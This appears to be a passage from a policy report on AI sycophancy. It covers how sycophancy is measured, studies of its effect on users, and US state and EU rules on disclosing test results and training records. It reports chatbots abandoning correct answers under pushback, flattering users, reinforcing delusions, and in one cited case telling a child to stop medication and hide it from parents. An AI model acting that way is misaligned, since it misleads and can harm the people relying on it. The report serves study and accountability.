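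A low flip rate is also not enough. A model that never changes its mind has a flip rate of zero, and it is no help to a user who has spotted a real mistake. A test therefore needs cases in which the user is right, with a rate of their own:

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers the model corrects after valid pushback}}{\text{answers that were wrong at first}}$$

A model that never changes its answers scores 0% on both flip rate and correction rate, and one that always changes them when a user pushes back scores close to 100% on both. A good model has a low flip rate and a high correction rate. Testers should also repeat some questions without pushback, because models' answers vary by chance and only the changes beyond that variation are due to the user.

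Measured sycophancy depends heavily on how long the user keeps arguing. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) presents SPINE, a test in which a second language model plays a mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns and adapts to the answers. The test has 100 questions that rest on a false assumption and 100 unethical requests. All seven models tested, including four commercial systems, gave in more often as the conversation went on, so a test that stops after one or two objections will underestimate the problem. The adaptive user also overcame more resistance than a prewritten script did.

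Emotional appeals were the tactic in SPINE most strongly associated with models giving in. A frightened person asking about her medication will probably make such appeals without meaning them as a tactic. Where Huang could inspect the reasoning a model wrote before answering, the reasoning often still contained the correct position even though the answer conceded the point. In those cases ignorance doesn't explain the error, and a test of the model's medical knowledge would not have revealed it.

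Stored information about the user also affects sycophancy, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with user profiles. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) reports a similar pattern using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles of the user were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a reported 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when given synthetic context that came from no user.

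### Endorsement and the human baseline

No answer key can settle whether a user treated his sister badly, so testers compare the model with people. They begin with the endorsement rate:

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that endorse the user's action}}{\text{answers that endorse it} + \text{answers that reject it}}$$

They calculate this rate for the model and for human advisers on the same cases, and treat the model's excess over the human rate as sycophancy. If human advisers endorse the user in 40 of 100 cases and the model does so in 60, the model's rate is 20 percentage points higher (60 − 40), or 50% higher (60/40 − 1), which is equally correct but sounds much worse.

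The choice of cases matters even more than the choice of unit. If the model endorsed all 40 of the users whom the advisers endorsed, plus 20 others, the same answers can produce very different results depending on which cases are counted.

| Cases in the test | Advisers endorse | Model endorses | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40% | 60% | 20 | 50% more |
| Only the 60 users whom the advisers did not endorse | 0% | 33% | 33 | Undefined (division by zero) |
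| All 100, plus 100 easy cases where everyone endorses the user | 70% | 80% | 10 | 14% more |

A developer could lower the sycophancy figure by adding easy cases, and a critic could raise it by keeping only cases where the user is in the wrong.

A test made up entirely of users in the wrong would also give a perfect score to a model that endorsed nobody. Adding users who are in the right would expose such a model, but the overall endorsement rate could still mislead. If the advisers endorsed 40 of the 100 users, a model that endorsed 40 at random would match their rate exactly but agree with them on only about 52 cases (16 that both endorse and 36 that both reject). A useful report would therefore give separate results for the users the advisers endorsed and those they did not.

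Some researchers avoid the human baseline by comparing a model with itself. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) presented the same Reddit posts to seven models both as a third party's story and as the user's own. When the story was the user's own, the models consistently softened or withheld criticism. The gap was largest when the user seemed lonely or distressed. The models often became noncommittal instead of agreeing outright, and an endorsement rate excludes noncommittal answers.

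This method has its own weakness, since a model that condemns everyone shows no gap. Some of the softening may be ordinary tact, which most people would want from a human adviser too. But the method doesn't need a panel of judges, and it isolates the effect of the story being the user's own.

### Eleven models compared with human advisers

The most prominent study of endorsement appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on three sets of prompts:

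- 3,027 general requests for advice, each paired with a human answer from Reddit or a professional columnist
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault, all chosen because the readers had blamed the poster
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

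On the general requests, the models' endorsement rate was on average "48% higher" than the human advisers'. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The study's abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49% "more often than humans".

The headline figure of 49% is easy to misread because the study's chart shows the gap between each model and the human advisers in percentage points. The human advisers endorsed the user 39% of the time. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the gaps ranged from 38 points for a small Mistral model to 55 for one of Meta's Llama models. The average gap of 48 points puts the average model at about 87%, which is about 123% higher than the human rate. The headline makes the result sound smaller than it was, because 49% more than 39% would be only about 58%.

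Like the formula above, the study's 87% rate counts only explicit endorsements and rejections. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that GPT-4o graded the answers. Human annotators found that it could reliably tell endorsement from rejection, but not implicit endorsement from neutrality, so the main results leave out the implicit and neutral answers. For the median model, this left answers to 885 of the 3,027 general requests, or 29%, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a quarter of all answers. When Cheng and colleagues counted the excluded answers in several other ways, the models still endorsed users much more than people did, so the direction of the result looks solid even if its size depends on the method.

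The human baseline is also demanding. The Reddit answers were those that other readers had voted to the top, and columnists are paid to give opinions, so a user's friends might well have been kinder. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's judgements may reflect the norms of a particular population, but report that the result for the conflicts held with other baselines, including the judgements of paid online workers.

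The 51% for the Reddit conflicts needs more caution. The models had to answer with a bare verdict, which is not how people give advice, and a coin toss would have cleared about half of the posters. Readers had blamed every poster in the set, so a model that blamed everyone would have scored perfectly, and the figure can't distinguish siding with users from being bad at judging conflicts. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions other research in which changing the pronouns or tone of such posts could flip a model's advice. Calacci told the magazine that the study's results may therefore be "a bit of a floor", but a verdict that changes with the pronouns could also mean that the model is unreliable.

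Finally, Cheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the study is good evidence that sycophancy was widespread in 2025 but only weak evidence about any model on sale now.

### Effects on the people who ask

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum in which readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight turns. The chatbot took the side of only half of them.

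People who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the live chat were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it without reducing its effect on their judgement, which suggests that a general warning label may not be enough.

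The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, but it compares only two opposite stances. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No group talked to a balanced chatbot or went without one. The researchers also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably right not to apologise. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance can sway people about their own lives after eight exchanges, but it can't show how much worse off they are than if they had never asked. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody followed up to see who apologised.

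Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who got no AI advice, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included dividing money between investments, giving to a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants stated which way they leaned, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

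The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments overall. (This measure distinguishes contrarian models from sycophantic ones, because a chatbot that always disagreed would get a negative score.) Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone, although they should have ended up further apart if sycophancy hardens people's views. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected them to end up further apart.

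The paper's preferred explanation is that the chatbot still supplied useful facts and counterarguments, and that users who expect flattery discount it. The more sycophantic chatbot, with a bias of 59 points, brought people together less but did not drive them apart. People who used AI less than weekly also benefited less from the advice, which fits the idea that regular users have learned to discount flattery.

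Users' preferences also differed between the two studies. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas Cheng's participants preferred the chatbot that took their side. These findings are compatible, because Cheng's alternative chatbot told people they were in the wrong, while Conlon and Schwardmann's already agreed with them a good deal. People may like about as much validation as they currently get and not want more.

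When people use AI for advice, the subject probably matters most, so it would be a mistake to extend either Conlon and Schwardmann's result or Cheng's to all advice. Someone choosing between investments has facts to learn and little pride at stake, as in most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, while someone who has just quarrelled with her partner is much closer to Cheng's participants. Anthropic's study of its own conversations also found far more sycophancy in relationship advice than in requests for guidance overall.

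### Whether models are becoming more sycophantic

Many of the early tests date from 2023, when Sharma and colleagues showed that the assistants of the time changed correct answers when challenged and adjusted their feedback to what users liked. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) checked how well such results have held up. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, each on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to each effect and classed the finding as expired if the effect's size in September 2026 was a fifth or less of the original.

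By that standard, 44% of the 50 findings had expired and another 34% had weakened. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. Only three of the 50 had grown stronger. One of these was the tendency to match praise to the user's preference, such as praising a poem more because the user said she likes it.

Excessive praise has become more common in AI models, while giving in to simple pushback, the best-known form of sycophancy, has become less common. A likely reason is that developers can more easily train models not to give in, because the right answer is known in those cases. Newer models also know more, which helps them keep to correct answers.

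Huang's finding that current models still give in under pressure doesn't necessarily contradict the results of older tests, which were shorter. A model that withstands one or two objections can still give in at the twentieth, particularly if the user varies the argument. Developers may also have trained their models on the older tests.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no increase over time in a different behaviour, the tendency to favour arguments on the user's side. They sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each side of their 30 decisions, to 102 other models from 17 companies. This result doesn't conflict with the growth in praise, because their messages concerned economic choices and they examined only the first reply.

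A law passed in 2023 might reasonably have required developers to publish how often their models changed an answer when a user objected in a short test, since that was the standard example of sycophancy. Most developers could now report good results, but the public would not learn whether their models give undeserved praise, give in at the twentieth objection, or leave out things that someone in distress needs to hear.

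## Demands to publish sycophancy results, and what developers publish

On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general (2025) sent 13 companies a list of 16 requests, one of which was to publish the results of sycophancy tests before releasing a model. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with smaller companies that sell companion chatbots. The letter created no new duty, but the companies had reason to take it seriously because an attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can sue companies under the state's consumer protection laws. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts, two Republicans and two Democrats, led the effort. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) does not list California among the signers, although 11 of the 13 companies have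 addresses there.

### What the attorneys general asked for

The attorneys general began their letter with deaths, poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis that news reports had linked to chatbots. In one of their examples, which resembles the hard case, a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication, then explained how to hide this from the parents. This is worse than sycophancy, since the chatbot apparently gave the instruction unprompted. Much of the letter also treats sycophancy together with other faults, such as sexual conversations with children.

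Its definition of sycophancy, that a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", would be hard to test because it describes a motive and testers can only count answers. The definition's examples are more useful: flattery, too much agreement, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Several come from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The definition omits abandoning a right answer under pushback, the behaviour researchers most readily call sycophantic.

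The letter's other main term, "delusional output", is far broader. It covers anything "either false or likely to mislead the user", such as a wrong train time, as well as answers in which a chatbot presents itself as human. Several of the requests apply to both kinds of output, so a company that took them literally would have to log every known mistake its chatbot made.

The attorneys general relied on laws that long predate chatbots. State laws require companies to warn users of risks and protect children's privacy online, and forbid them from marketing defective products or engaging in unfair or deceptive practices. The attorneys general added that a chatbot might break criminal laws against encouraging crime or suicide, and laws against giving mental health advice without a licence. None of these laws requires companies to publish test results. To sue a company for keeping its results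 private, a state would probably have to argue that doing so deceived customers or left them without a warning they needed.

Four of the 16 requests deal mainly with publication. The attorneys general asked the companies to:

- let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval (request 8c)
- keep a public log of incidents and corrections, publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and, after detecting a problem, publish the specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations (request 9)
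- report publicly on datasets, sources and areas where a model could show bias, sycophancy or delusions (request 11)
- commit publicly to releasing safety test results, including those on sycophancy, before rollouts (request 12).

Request 12 covers only tests that companies have already run, but under request 2, companies would test for harmful sycophantic output before releasing a model publicly. Together, the two requests would have applied to the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Request 9 would have added some training documentation afterwards, perhaps including the weight of the reward based on users' ratings. The letter covers reliability evidence only indirectly, through tests for "delusional" output. It doesn't specify how to measure either kind of output, so a company could satisfy request 12 with whichever sycophancy test suited it.

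The attorneys general also used companies' voluntary disclosures against them. To argue that user ratings can make models sycophantic, and that developers know this, they cited OpenAI's detailed account of its mistake and the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. Much of the evidence therefore came from two of the companies that had published most about the problem, and the attorneys general were threatening both with legal action. A company that had studied sycophancy but published nothing gave them less to cite.

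### Where the wording came from

Five weeks earlier, on 3 November, Georgetown Law (2025) had published a brief with 17 proposed measures against sycophancy. The attorneys general adopted many of them almost word for word. Georgetown's last measure was that companies "publicly commit to releasing safety testing results (including sycophancy evaluations) before rollouts", and request 12 differs mainly in adding delusional outputs. The requests for complaint statistics, a public incident log and details of changes to training also come from the brief. Request 11 copies the brief's phrase "perform mandatory public reporting", which makes sense in a document aimed partly at policymakers but is odd in a letter that cannot make reporting mandatory.

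The attorneys general left out Georgetown's request that companies publish their internal research on particular causes of sycophancy: whether long-term memory reinforces unsafe beliefs, how session length affects the frequency of sycophantic answers, and whether the training data rewards agreement or flattery. These were the most specific items in Georgetown's brief, and later experiments by Huang and Calacci supported the concerns about session length and memory. A company can report a good result from a short test without memory, even though such a test would not detect either effect.

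The attorneys general also demanded that outsiders be allowed to test models before release and publish freely. Georgetown had only asked companies how many outside researchers they gave access to. The new demand might be more useful than the omitted research, because it doesn't depend on the company to choose the test.

### The companies' answers and the lawsuits

The attorneys general asked the companies to confirm their commitment by 16 January 2026, by email to four state lawyers. They didn't ask the companies to publish their replies, and any promises the companies made seem to have stayed private. In an early response, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Epoch Times (*Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*) that the company was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns in it. The spokesperson described OpenAI's work on users in distress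 but didn't mention test results. Microsoft declined to comment.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it in their own courts. Florida and five of these eight states had signed the letter. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all of the eight except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so the group is much less bipartisan than the letter's signatories.

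Sycophancy is central to these cases. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "overly agreeable" and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

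Lawsuits can uncover information that companies would never publish, because each side can demand the other's internal documents. If OpenAI's staff measured ChatGPT's agreeableness and discussed how it affected usage, the states' lawyers may eventually read about it, but the public may not, since courts often let companies keep such documents confidential. The evidence would also arrive late and describe old models. But the sums at stake can be far larger than the penalties in the frontier AI laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

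### State laws on companion chatbots

Legislatures passed new laws, mostly to protect children, while the attorneys general relied on existing ones. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all 12 laws passed by September required chatbots to disclose that they are AI and required companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten of the laws added protections for minors. Colorado also restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as lawyers, dietitians or health care providers, a rule more directly related to the advice chatbots give.

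Some of these laws require the company to post its suicide protocol online, including California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026. A parent can therefore read how a chatbot is supposed to respond to a suicidal teenager, but not how often it responds that way.

Two laws signed in autumn 2026 go further by addressing flattery itself. New York's law bans it for minors. California's requires companies to take precautions against it and have an outside auditor check them.

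### New York bans flattery of minors

Governor Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, developed it with the office of state Attorney General Letitia James, who had signed the letter to the companies. The law bars companies from offering minors 12 "unsafe AI companion features", one of which is to "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user".

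The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines neither word and sets no threshold. A feature counts if it produces such an answer "at any point" in an interaction. Under a literal reading, a chatbot telling a 15-year-old that her mediocre poem is wonderful is one violation, with a penalty of up to $25,000. It is unclear whether telling her that the poem is promising would also be a violation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue rules under the law and could use them to define sycophancy, ideally by naming a test.

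The ban may also affect many adults. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, which includes ChatGPT as well as virtual girlfriends. Narrow tools, such as a customer service bot that cannot discuss anything else, are exempt. A company may offer the banned features only to users it has verified as adults, so a company that doesn't check ages would have to remove them for everyone. But the ban doesn't protect verified adults, such as the woman in the hard case, from flattery.

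Another of the 12 features is using information about a user's health or personal life from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. Banning this could reduce sycophancy more reliably than banning sycophancy itself, because there is evidence that memory of a user makes models more agreeable. Compliance is also much easier to check.

The law does not require a company to test its chatbot or publish anything about it. The attorney general will run a website for complaints and otherwise depend on investigations to find violations. A careful company would still test for sycophancy to avoid penalties, but it would have a strong reason to keep the results private, because publishing a sycophancy rate of 3% would mean admitting that its chatbot broke the law in 3% of the test conversations.

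### California requires audits but keeps most results private

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), drops the earlier bill's phrase "excessively sycophantic". It instead requires operators (the companies that make a companion chatbot available) to take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. This is easier to comply with than New York's ban, since a company does not break the law if its reasonable precautions sometimes fail. It is also narrower, since it does not cover a chatbot that agrees with a child's false belief without praise or flattery. Another provision would cover that chatbot if it encouraged self-harm, drinking or disordered eating.

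The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. As in New York, operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

From July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluations for harms the law covers, such as physical harm or severe psychological harm. It must also cite the public benchmarks the operator consulted, describe any private tests and, if the operator relied on public benchmarks alone, justify doing so. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance.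 The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would arguably have qualified, regardless of what OpenAI expected it to do.

An independent auditor must then check whether the operator complies. No other US law requires such risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

Operators that admit children must publish a child safety policy, with a "high-level description" of how they prevent harm and of their measures against 14 listed behaviours, including flattery. They must also publish a high-level summary of each audit within 90 days of receiving it. They do not have to publish the risk assessment, which would contain any sycophancy results. The full audit report, which documents how the operator tested whether its precautions work, also remains private. The attorney general can demand a copy "for cause"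 but must keep it confidential. An operator could therefore meet its publication duties by stating that it trains its chatbot to avoid excessive praise and publishing an auditor's finding that it has a policy to that effect, without reporting how often the chatbot praises users excessively.

Earlier versions of the bill would have made more information public. They required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, according to bill summaries collected by CalMatters (2026). In the version described by the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 1119*, the report would have summarised each audit and described industry trends, and qualified researchers could have studied anonymised audit data. Legislators dropped both the report and the researcher access. The final law includes a finding that limiting public access is necessary to protect companies' proprietary information.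 Protecting that information is a fair reason to withhold a company's methods, but a weak reason to withhold how often its chatbot flatters users, because any competitor could estimate that by using the chatbot.

Even the summaries are not due for some time, because existing chatbots need their first audit by 1 January 2029 and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. That exemption is likely to cover many companies that specialise in companion chatbots. Some of them build on other developers' models, and SB 1119 does not require those developers to share their own sycophancy results with them.

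### Sycophancy figures in system cards

Developers have voluntarily published the clearest sycophancy figures. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had all published some, but each measured something different.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports sycophancy scores, where lower is better, on a fixed set of messages resembling real use of ChatGPT. It also reports that sycophancy in samples of real conversations fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users compared with the latest GPT-4o, but it doesn't give the rates before and after. OpenAI had rewarded the new model in training for low sycophancy, so the test measured something close to what the model had been trained to do.

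xAI used a public test drawn from the work of Sharma and colleagues, which checks whether a user's suggestion leads the model to a wrong answer. Its model cards for Grok 4 in August and Grok 4.1 in November showed a marked deterioration. xAI deserves some credit for publishing this.

Anthropic tests for sycophancy by having one model play the user in long simulated conversations while another grades the answers. In December 2025 it reported large improvements on this measure. It also had its new models continue real conversations that had gone wrong with older models. Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three tested, corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. A reader who saw only the first result would have had too favorable an impression of the models.

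When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it described the model as less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave no figure for this in the model card. Meta did not report on sycophancy in its April 2025 model card for Llama 4.

| Developer | What it measured | Result | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Score on private messages resembling real use | GPT-4o: 0.145; GPT-5's main model: 0.052 | No |
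| xAI | Effect of a user's wrong suggestion on factual answers | Grok 4: 0.07; Grok 4.1: 0.19 with reasoning, 0.23 without | Largely, since the test is public |
| Anthropic | Grades for simulated conversations | Claude 4.5 models: 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 | Partly, with a similar tool it has released |
| Google | No published measure | "Reduced" | No |
| Meta | No published measure | None | No |

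Each of the three sets of figures allows a comparison between a developer's own models, which is what someone deciding whether to trust an update needs, but not between developers. GPT-5's score of 0.052 does not show that it is less sycophantic than Grok 4, which scored 0.07, because the first score grades behaviour in ordinary conversations and the second concerns factual questions with a misleading hint. All five companies have replaced these models and may have changed their tests, so the figures are evidence of how developers report sycophancy, not of how sycophantic today's chatbots are.

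Comparing results over time also requires a developer to keep using the same test. Georgetown Law raised this problem in November 2025, after OpenAI published figures on how ChatGPT responds to users with signs of psychosis or thoughts of self-harm. OpenAI had warned that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones" and had not committed to updating the figures regularly. Developers have a good reason to change tests, since old ones become too easy. They could keep results comparable by running the old and new tests side by side for one release.

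### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude models, using simulated users over many turns. It found some sycophancy in every model except o3. In the worst cases, a model at first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then after a few more turns began to encourage the delusions. This was most common in GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

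Anthropic tested both companies' models with the same method, so the results allowed a comparison that system cards could not. Anthropic had little reason to be lenient with a rival, and the finding about its own model makes the rest more believable. However, Anthropic had developed its tests while working on Claude, so they may have suited some models better than others. OpenAI tested Claude on other subjects, including hallucination and resistance to misuse, so Claude's sycophancy did not get the same outside scrutiny.

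Both companies tested models that people were already using, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Outside testers would need access before release to warn users in time. In request 8c, the attorneys general asked for academics and civil society groups to have such access, but neither New York's law nor California's provides it.

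## Training documentation

An outside tester with early access could find that a new model flatters people, but would have to guess why without the developer's training records. Several laws now require developers to disclose some of these records, but legislators were thinking mainly of copyright and privacy, so the parts that would explain flattery tend to be missing or confidential.

### Four kinds of record

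People use "training documentation" for four different things:

- what data went into the model
- how the developer trained it, stage by stage
- what rewards, and what instructions to human raters, shaped its answers
- how the developer intended it to behave.

The rewards and the raters' instructions affect sycophancy most directly. Suppose that during post-training a model writes two replies to the woman who is about to stop taking her medication, one warning her and one praising her courage. Which reply the training reinforces depends on how the developer scores them, not on which medical texts the model has read. If the instructions ask raters to prefer a warm, supportive tone, they may pick the praise without judging whether the advice is sound. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) counts instructions to data workers among the things a company should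 disclose, but none of the laws discussed below mentions them.

Training data matters mostly where it helps determine the rewards, as datasets of people's choices between answers do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that such datasets can differ sharply in how far they favour agreement. The much larger body of text from the first stage of training is less informative. A model may pick up some deference from it, but knowing that a developer used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, would not help predict whether the model gives in to a user who pushes back.

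A description of the method can also be too general to help, since almost every developer uses reinforcement learning from human feedback or something like it. Knowing how hard the training pushed towards high scores would be more useful, because a small bias in the reward grows with that pressure. A statement of intended behaviour lets readers tell whether the developer regards flattery as a fault, though it doesn't explain flattery.

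### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, whatever the size of the company or the model, if the system was released in 2022 or later. Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt. The developer must post the documentation on its own website, and the law doesn't require a fuller version for regulators.

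The text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items for the developer to summarise. They fall into four groups:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- **Contents:** the number of data points, their types, and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
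- **Dates:** when the developer collected the data and when it first used them
- **Purpose and treatment:** how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data.

Most of these disclosures would interest authors who suspect that a company trained on their books, but the statute also covers post-training. It counts fine-tuning as training, and where a dataset has labels, the developer must describe "the types of labels used". A user's thumbs-up on an answer is a label in the ordinary sense. The developer must also post documentation before releasing an update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including through fine-tuning. On paper, AB 2013 is therefore better suited than SB 53 to an update like the one to GPT-4o.

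The weakness is that the law requires only a "high-level summary". Conventus Law points out that it does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism, so the state's attorney general would probably have to rely on general consumer protection law. (xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court.)

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs, which shows how little a company may think it has to write. OpenAI lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its sources, a phrase broad enough to cover a private conversation, an example answer written by a doctor, or a thumbs-down. It does not describe any type of label. It refers readers to its system cards for more, but the law requires it to post the twelve items. A reader could not tell from this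 page how GPT-4o's training differed from that of any other model.

Other developers may well do the same. The law firm Goodwin (2026) wrote in January that many seemed to have been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic published, and would probably base their own disclosures on it.

### What the EU requires, and for whom

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold for systemic risk. It requires a technical file for the regulator, separate information for businesses that build on the model, and a summary for the public.

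The technical file is the most revealing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, it must cover the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and the developer must give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the required details, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Post-training optimises for a reward, so this last item comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring developers to disclose their rewards. A developer might still write only "helpfulness and human preferences". The AI Office could then ask for more, but it would have to keep the answer confidential.

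Annex XII lists the information a developer must give to businesses that build the model into their own products, such as the bank with a chatbot. It includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the formats it accepts and the type and origin of its training data. It has no equivalent of the line about what the model optimises for. However, as Taylor Wessing, a law firm, summarises the duty, the information must give such businesses "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A tendency to agree with customers who are wrong is a limitation, so a bank could reasonably ask for test results. It is unsettled whether a developer would have to supply them.

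Developers that signed the Transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice can meet both duties with a single Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream businesses. The description of the training process, including post-training, is for the authorities. Signatories must update the form when the facts change and keep old versions for ten years, so an official investigating a complaint in 2030 could find out how a developer trained a model in 2027. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require them to publish any.

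The public summary follows a compulsory template. Even developers of free, open-source models must publish the summary, although most of them are exempt from the technical file and from Annex XII. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary must cover all stages of training, including post-training. Developers must say, yes or no, whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or with their other products, and describe those products in general terms. They must name the models that generated synthetic data, which includes feedback from AI graders. A catch-all section covers human-labelled datasets and human feedback for reinforcement learning.

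All of these are questions about data. The Commission deliberately left confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", and developers don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources. A developer could therefore complete the template honestly and in full without identifying any reward used in training, because the template is meant chiefly to help copyright holders and people whose personal data may be in the training set. The notice mentions consumers once, to say that their interests "may also be relevant". Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that current data transparency policies often fall short of their aims. Meeting those aims would not necessarily help with sycophancy, because explaining a model's behaviour was never one of the main ones.

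Updates to the summary can also come too late. A developer that trains a model further must normally update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a "materially significant" difference to it, but the faulty GPT-4o was in service for less than a week.

### Two summaries from 2026

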